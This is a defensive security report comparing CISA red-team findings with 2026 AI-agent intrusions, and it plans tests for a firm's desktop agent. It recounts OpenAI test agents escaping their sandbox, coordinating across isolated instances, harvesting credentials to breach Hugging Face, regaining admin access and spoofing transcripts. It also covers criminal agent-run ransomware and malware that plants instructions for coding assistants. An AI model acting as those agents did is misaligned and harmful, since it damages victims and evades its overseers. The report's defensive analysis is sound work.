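WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) attributes the utility's speed to staff who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act, rather than to a bigger budget. WaterISAC is a security body for the water sector, so it has some reason to praise a utility. Its explanation fits what happened at Organisation A, where analysts had no written procedure for escalating an alert and tended to wait. But the two organisations also differed in other ways,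 and comparing only two can't show which difference mattered most.

### Which controls worked

In the table, "bypassed" means that the control existed but the team got around it. A dash marks a control with no clear result.

| Control | February 2023 | July 2024 | November 2024 | August 2026, A | August 2026, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint monitoring | Bypassed | Present, alerts often unread | Effective against phishing, then bypassed | Present, alerts ignored | Effective at entry |
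| Prompt response by staff | Mostly absent | Absent | Effective on Linux | Absent | Effective |
| Limited account rights | Absent | Absent | Bypassed | – | Absent |
| Safe delegation and certificate settings | Absent | – | Absent | Absent | – |
| No readable passwords or keys in files | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Service passwords that resist guessing | Effective | Absent | Effective | – | – |
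| Second sign-in factor | Effective for one system | – | – | – | Absent for some accounts |
| Barriers around the most sensitive networks | Effective | Absent | Effective | – | Effective |
| Conditional access for software accounts | – | – | – | Absent | Absent |

All five organisations had left passwords or keys where the team could read them. Strong service account passwords resisted cracking where organisations had them. In the November 2024 exercise, the team failed to crack the password of any of the 115 service accounts it tried, but it didn't need to because it had found an unprotected certificate.

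Endpoint monitoring caught something in every exercise, if only a well-known malicious file. It was weakest once the team began using real accounts, because it mostly detects malicious software. In the November 2024 advisory, CISA criticised the organisation for relying too heavily on it and neglecting the network between machines. In several cases, though, people were at fault rather than the software. An alert for new domain administrators would have caught one of the conspicuous events in the November exercise, but somebody had turned it off. The alert appeared when the organisation turned it back on and the team repeated the event.

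More alerts would probably have made Organisation A's problem worse. Its staff needed fewer false alarms, an up-to-date record of who owned each machine, and permission to isolate a machine before they were certain it was compromised.

The cloud findings are the most discouraging. Neither organisation in the 2026 advisory had conditional access rules for the accounts that software uses or a process for revoking stolen tokens. Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026) reports that CISA's red team has never seen an organisation use conditional access rules for such accounts during its assessments. The team read employees' mail at both organisations through applications with broad permissions, much as the intruders did at Microsoft in 2024. An agent identity with similar permissions would carry a similar risk, and Organisation B's quick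 work on laptops would not have reduced it.

### How far the results apply to a hijacked agent

Five organisations are a small sample. Even in a random sample, five takeovers out of five would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 55%, because 0.55^5 is about 5%. This sample was not random, since four of the organisations had asked for a test and CISA publishes few of its exercises. It is hard to tell which way this biases the results, because organisations that ask may be more careful than average or may already suspect a problem. But CISA says its teams gain access to Active Directory in most of their exercises, which suggests that these five were not unusual.

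The red teams were also skilled people with months to work, and they adapted when something failed. An attacker who plants a message in a supplier's email and hopes an agent will obey it has much less control. The Cato Networks and Sophos tests suggest that a capable AI agent may supply some of the missing skill, though nobody had hijacked the agents in those tests.

An outsider who takes over the machine an agent runs on is in much the same position as a red team on a phished workstation. Either could exploit a badly configured certificate template or an administrator's password in a shared folder. The red team's results should therefore apply fairly well to this kind of hijacking.

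The red teams' findings apply less well to an agent that has only been misled, because without a command line such an agent could not exploit most of the directory weaknesses the teams used. It could still find a readable password in a shared folder and send it to someone able to exploit them.

The exercises may make defence look easier than it would be against a hijacked agent, because the teams had to get malicious software onto an employee's machine, which gave defenders a chance to catch them. Defenders at two organisations did stop phishing at that point. A hijacked agent needs no new software, so it might never raise the kind of alert that led Organisation B to isolate a laptop in two minutes.

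The published accounts describe no attempt to hijack an AI agent, so they provide no direct evidence about containers, runtime protection or other controls made for agents. An organisation that wants such evidence will have to test its own controls.

### Adding an agent's machine to an exercise

Few firms can expect CISA to test their networks. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the proposed 2027 budget would cut the agency's vulnerability assessments for critical infrastructure by about 60%, which could mean 240 fewer penetration tests. In October, CISA and the National Security Agency issued voluntary guidance on testing AI systems, but it is for the companies that develop frontier models (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Pellworth would have to hire testers and decide for itself what counts as a pass.

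The exercise should cover both an outsider who controls the clerk's laptop and an agent that obeys a harmless planted instruction. In the second case, the testers should proceed as if the agent obeyed, even if it refuses. An agent that obeys 0.3% of planted messages would still refuse 100 in a row about 74% of the time (0.997^100), and testers would learn little about the firm's other defences from those refusals.

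These objectives and criteria would suit Pellworth:

| The testers' objective | Pellworth passes if |
|---|---|
| Reach other machines from the clerk's laptop | Nothing on the laptop opens a machine that the clerk can't already use |
| Gain control of the directory | The testers find no path from the clerk's account to an administrator's account or a domain controller |
| Reach other people's cloud data | The agent's tokens open only the clerk's mail and approved files |
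| Get a marked document out through the agent | The document stays inside the firm even though the agent tries to send it |
| Remain unnoticed | Somebody reads the alert and isolates the laptop within 20 minutes |
| Pass off the agent's actions as the clerk's | An investigator identifies the agent from the records within an hour |
| Keep cloud access after the response | Copied tokens fail within 15 minutes at services that support early revocation, and within about an hour elsewhere |
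| Make the response itself disruptive | The clerk can keep working on another machine, and the nightly backup still runs |

The 20-minute limit is the slowest of Organisation B's three initial responses, so it reflects one utility's performance and is not an established standard. A firm with nobody on duty at night will fail a test at 2 a.m., but Pellworth should still run one then because some of its agents work overnight. If it can't afford a night shift, it could let software isolate laptops automatically and accept that it will occasionally isolate one by mistake.

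Pellworth should write down the expected reaction to each event before the exercise starts, as CISA did for its 13 conspicuous events in 2022. Otherwise it will be tempted to count any reaction as a success. If antivirus software deletes a malicious file from a domain controller and nobody asks how the file got there, Pellworth should record a successful block and a failed response, because CISA says such a deletion should start an urgent investigation.

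An organization should also change testers from time to time. The federal agency's defenders were used to their own internal red teams and missed nearly everything when CISA's team worked differently.

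## What stopped intrusions run by AI agents

CISA's red teams were people who had months to work. In three intrusions that investigators described in 2026, AI agents carried out most of the work, and two of the attacks took less than ten hours. In one intrusion, the agents had escaped from a test at OpenAI, and in the other two, criminals ran their own agents. None began with a hijacked agent on an employee's desktop, but the cases still show a firm like Pellworth how its defences might fare against software that can try thousands of routes through a network.

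### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off the safeguards that customers' models have so that the results would show the models' full ability. The agents were not supposed to have unrestricted internet access. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they got past that restriction on 8 July and looked for the answers to the test, some of which were stored at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

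OpenAI let outsiders examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI for METR, which evaluates AI models. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

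*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is the account by the victim, Hugging Face. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. No person directed the individual steps, and most actions achieved nothing. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds on average. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems.

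They started with access tokens that users had accidentally left in public places, including 14 in a single public dataset. Once inside, they collected much more powerful credentials:

- keys to cloud storage and temporary credentials for servers
- a key to the company's private network, through which they reached 181 devices
- a signing key, which let them forge identity tokens instead of stealing them
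- access to source code and to the company's internal messaging service
- the credential of a shared connector that had administrator rights over several clusters (groups of servers that the company manages together)

The most damage came through the connector. Somebody had given it those rights by mistake during setup, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. OpenAI calculates that the agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code on one machine to administrator control of several clusters. Like the help desk's right over Pellworth's backup account, the connector's rights were unnecessary and opened a path to almost everything.

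Hugging Face found that the agents opened no customer content except the test answers, which were in five datasets. OpenAI adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories. The harm was small compared with the access, probably because the agents were seeking very little of what they could reach. A ransomware group with the same credentials would have caused far more damage.

### Detection and response

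According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts the company's security alerts detected the intrusion by linking several signals. Several security tools had produced alerts during the attack, but the alerts did not get a high enough priority for staff to connect them in time, and it was a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day.

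The security team cut off the agents' network access on Monday 13 July. It rebuilt the affected servers, closed the flaws and replaced the stolen credentials, which is close to the order suggested for Pellworth. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution.

Working out which credentials to replace was difficult because the agents had disguised the data they took. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets. Hugging Face tried using commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own servers, and did in hours what would normally take days.

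A firm that relied on the simple search would have left three quarters of those secrets in use, which is a good reason to replace every secret an agent could have read. Pellworth probably couldn't run a large model itself, so it should arrange in advance for an outside specialist to run one.

| Control at Hugging Face | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of users' tokens | Failed | Users had left tokens where anyone could find them |
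| Limits on the shared connector | Failed | A setup error gave it administrator rights |
| Protection of the signing key | Failed | The agents could read it among a cluster's stored secrets |
| Limits on one server's temporary credentials | Held against one agent | The system refused its requests for wider access |
| Alerts from security tools | Too late | Nobody linked them until the agents had spread |
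| Blocking servers' access to cloud credentials | Too late | Hugging Face did this across the cluster only afterwards |
| Replacing stolen credentials | Too late to prevent the spread | It helped to shut the agents out |

In the fourth row, a narrow permission blocked one route to wider access but not another. One agent asked for wider access using a server's temporary credentials, and the system refused. Other agents got that access through the connector.

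It is less clear whether anything protected Hugging Face's software. The company checked its published packages and found them unaltered. OpenAI reports that an agent changed a private code repository and opened a draft request to merge the change, and that the request was closed without being merged. OpenAI does not say who closed it, and the agent could have done so to clean up, so this is weak evidence that a control worked.

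### The warnings at OpenAI

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had several chances to prevent the intrusion. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to the security test and decided they didn't need to stop it.

A second alert followed on 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a server that supplied them with software packages. Staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the server, so staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and a day later agents reached the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw. Closing the first route was the right repair, but it contained the agents only briefly because the same capable agents went back to work in much the same environment.

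The alert that led OpenAI to discover what had happened came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because an intruder had used them.

Agents had meanwhile regained administrator access at OpenAI. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a signing key and related material that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to create a new administrator credential. Revoking old credentials would not have prevented this, because anyone with the signing key could create more. The KRBTGT account's key poses the same risk in Pellworth's directory. OpenAI's staff also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

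According to noze, the METR investigation also found spoofed material in 7% of the agent transcripts it examined, which makes events harder to reconstruct. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors eventually saw. Even so, an investigator at Pellworth should check a desktop agent's activity history against records the agent can't write to, such as the mail service's log.

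### A ransom attack in under ten hours

Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a ransomware attack in which a person set the goals and AI agents carried out most of the steps. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* reports that the whole operation took less than ten hours and estimates that human operators would have needed around two weeks.

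The estimate is Unit 42's judgement and does not come from a controlled comparison. It also mixes elapsed time with working time. Two weeks is 336 hours of elapsed time, about 34 times as long as the attack, but a human team working eight hours a day for ten days would work only 80 hours, eight times as long. Elapsed time matters more to defenders, because they lose the nights and weekends when a human team would have rested and defenders might have noticed something.

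The agents searched the company's source code and found passwords and tokens that programmers had written into it. Some of these gave access to the system where the company stored its other secrets, including the main administrator credentials. The attacker at Vercel also looked for stored keys, but these agents could search many repositories at once. They then took cloud keys and used the company's AI services for further work, at the company's expense.

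In one part of the attack, the agents tried to add hidden access to the files that define the company's cloud systems, but branch protection blocked the change. This setting prevents anyone from changing the main version of a program's code without meeting conditions such as a colleague's approval. Unit 42 recommends making such protection "immutable" and requiring several people to review each change. Immutability matters because this attacker had administrator credentials and could turn off any rule that one administrator can turn off. Storm-0501 turned off many of the locks on its victim's data this way.

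The controls that failed were meant to keep secrets out of code and to limit the access a single token gave. Any response came too late to prevent the ransom demand. The branch protection worked, but it covered only one of many routes. The agents had already created several ways to return, through login keys, cloud accounts and automated jobs. Closing these one at a time would have let the attacker use the rest, so Unit 42 advises companies to revoke credentials, end sessions and isolate cloud accounts at the same time.

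The evidence that AI was responsible for the speed is fairly good. The attacker said so during the ransom negotiations, though that alone would be weak evidence because criminals often exaggerate their abilities. Unit 42 also found files that the agents used to pass information to each other, and scripts that it judged with high confidence to be AI-generated. The attacker also had an agent write an 80-page report for the victim on its security, with dozens of findings. However, Unit 42 sells services against this kind of attack, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger.

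### Google's six-hour credential theft

On 8 September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a criminal who used cooperating AI agents to steal credentials. The attacker compromised thousands of third-party credentials in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).

It is not entirely clear what the six hours covers. CyberInsider reports that the attacker built the system of agents and launched the operation in that time, so some of the theft may have happened later. If the six hours includes building the system, the attacker also prepared very quickly, which is more worrying than a quick theft with a finished tool. Unit 42 gave a human comparison, but this figure has none. Google based its report on Mandiant's intrusion investigations, its own tracking of attackers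 and activity it detected on its platforms.

CyberInsider also describes an intrusion from the second quarter of 2026, apparently the same case, in which the attacker took over an organisation's cloud systems and combined an AI coding chatbot with ready-made instructions for agents. The protections on the cloud systems and stored credentials failed, and the response was too slow to prevent the theft of thousands of credentials. John Hultquist, the Google group's chief analyst, expects criminals to choose attacks that are "faster than we can respond to". No control clearly held, so the case is more useful as evidence about speed than as a guide to which defences to buy.

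The September report also describes a case closer to a hijacked desktop agent. Since April, a criminal group called TeamPCP has used malware called DUSTMAKER, which steals credentials and plants material in the workspaces of AI coding assistants to try to influence the victim's own agent. The group gets in through tampered software packages, so the practical defence is to control which packages developers can install.

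### What carries over to a desktop agent

Exposed credentials would be as useful to an attacker who controlled Pellworth's purchasing agent as they were in these cases. Removing readable passwords and keys would help against all the attackers described here, and would have helped against CISA's red teams.

The speed may carry over too, depending on what the outsider controls. An outsider who controls the clerk's laptop could run several attacking agents from it and work about as fast as the criminals in Unit 42's case. An outsider who has only planted a message in a supplier's email would usually be much slower, because they have to rely on one office agent continuing to obey, using tools chosen for office work.

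The models' safeguards are another difference. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the tendency to break into forbidden systems could fall to less than 1% of its level in the tests when the models ran with its normal coding product's instructions and surrounding software. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI examined. These are OpenAI's own results on its own products, produced after an embarrassing incident, but they suggest that a hijacked office agent would be worse at breaking into systems than an agent that a criminal has set up for the purpose.

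OpenAI's agents moved through Hugging Face's cloud servers, and Unit 42's case centred on source code and cloud keys. Neither account includes a test of Active Directory's certificate templates, tiering or help-desk permissions. Most of a purchasing clerk's work also has no exact equivalent of branch protection, although requiring a second person to approve a new administrator or a change of bank details follows the same principle.

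Unlike the attackers in these cases, a hijacked desktop agent has the advantage of starting inside the company with a valid sign-in, so it can skip the stage in which OpenAI's agents spent two days looking for a way into Hugging Face.

### Does AI change the problem?

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the speed and autonomy of these intrusions are new but the techniques are mostly familiar. On this view, companies still need narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and close monitoring of the accounts that software uses. OpenAI writes that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules" of intrusions, but adds that they call for stricter defences.

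Unit 42's case fits this view well because the attacker needed no previously unknown flaw. The Hugging Face case fits less well because the agents found several unknown flaws in OpenAI's package server, work that used to require a skilled researcher. Willison (2026), a software developer, concludes that the best models without safeguards will find an exploit if one exists. But the most damaging step inside Hugging Face used a connector with too many rights, a problem that an ordinary permissions review could have found.

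Others argue that the number of attempts changes which defences are good enough. Hugging Face agrees that a capable person could have exploited the same weaknesses, but writes that "Volume is what changes the defensive problem." The successful route was one among thousands of failures, and staff had to connect faint signals from several systems while the agents kept trying new routes. SC Media argues that a person has to decide when a target is no longer worth the time, while an agent can spend thousands of actions on dead ends.

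Making more attempts helps an attacker when a defence only makes weaknesses hard to find, but not when the defence removes them. Suppose each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a usable weakness, and the chances are independent. A person who tries 200 things has about a 2% chance of success, while agents that try 17,600 have about an 83% chance. If the firm has removed the weakness, the chance is zero in both cases. Real attempts aren't independent, because agents learn from failures and also repeat them, but removing a weakness still protects against any number of attempts, while hiding it doesn't. A forgotten password in an obscure folder used to be fairly safe because nobody would bother to look there, but agents have mostly ended that protection.

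Speed affects scheduled checks in the same way. If Pellworth reviews its application grants once a week, an intrusion lasting two weeks will overlap with two reviews. A ten-hour intrusion has a 6% chance of overlapping with one (10 hours out of 168), and even a daily check would probably miss it. Reviews are no longer a good way to catch an intrusion in progress, but they are still worth doing because reviewers can remove a dangerous grant before anyone uses it.

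Decoys like the canary objects that the Australian Signals Directorate recommends may become more valuable. SANS, a security training organisation, recommends placing false accounts, credentials and servers throughout a network. It argues that each of the agents' early probes looked too minor for anyone to escalate, and that agents have trouble telling real credentials from fake ones. If Pellworth left a fake administrator password in a shared folder, a single attempt to use it would raise an alarm, and nobody would have to find a pattern among thousands of events. SANS's reasoning is plausible, and decoys are easy enough to set up that they are worth trying, but SANS doesn't measure how often they fool agents, and better agents may learn to recognise them.

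The familiar repairs are therefore still the right ones, and the Storm Center is correct that AI is no excuse to neglect them. But a firm that has made most of them can no longer count on an attacker missing the remaining weaknesses, or on having several days to notice an intrusion. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in November that attackers are increasingly using groups of autonomous agents, and it had already published advice on recovering from "machine-speed intrusions" in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). This makes preparation more urgent even for firms that never give their employees an agent.

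The biggest change for Pellworth would be who is allowed to act on an alert. A person who needs half an hour to read one is fast enough against an intruder who needs two weeks, and may still be fast enough against one who needs ten hours. But that person can't help between Friday evening and Monday morning, which strengthens the case for letting software isolate laptops and suspend agents automatically. Because this software could disable any account, an intruder who took it over could lock out the whole firm, so Pellworth would have to protect it as carefully as a domain controller.
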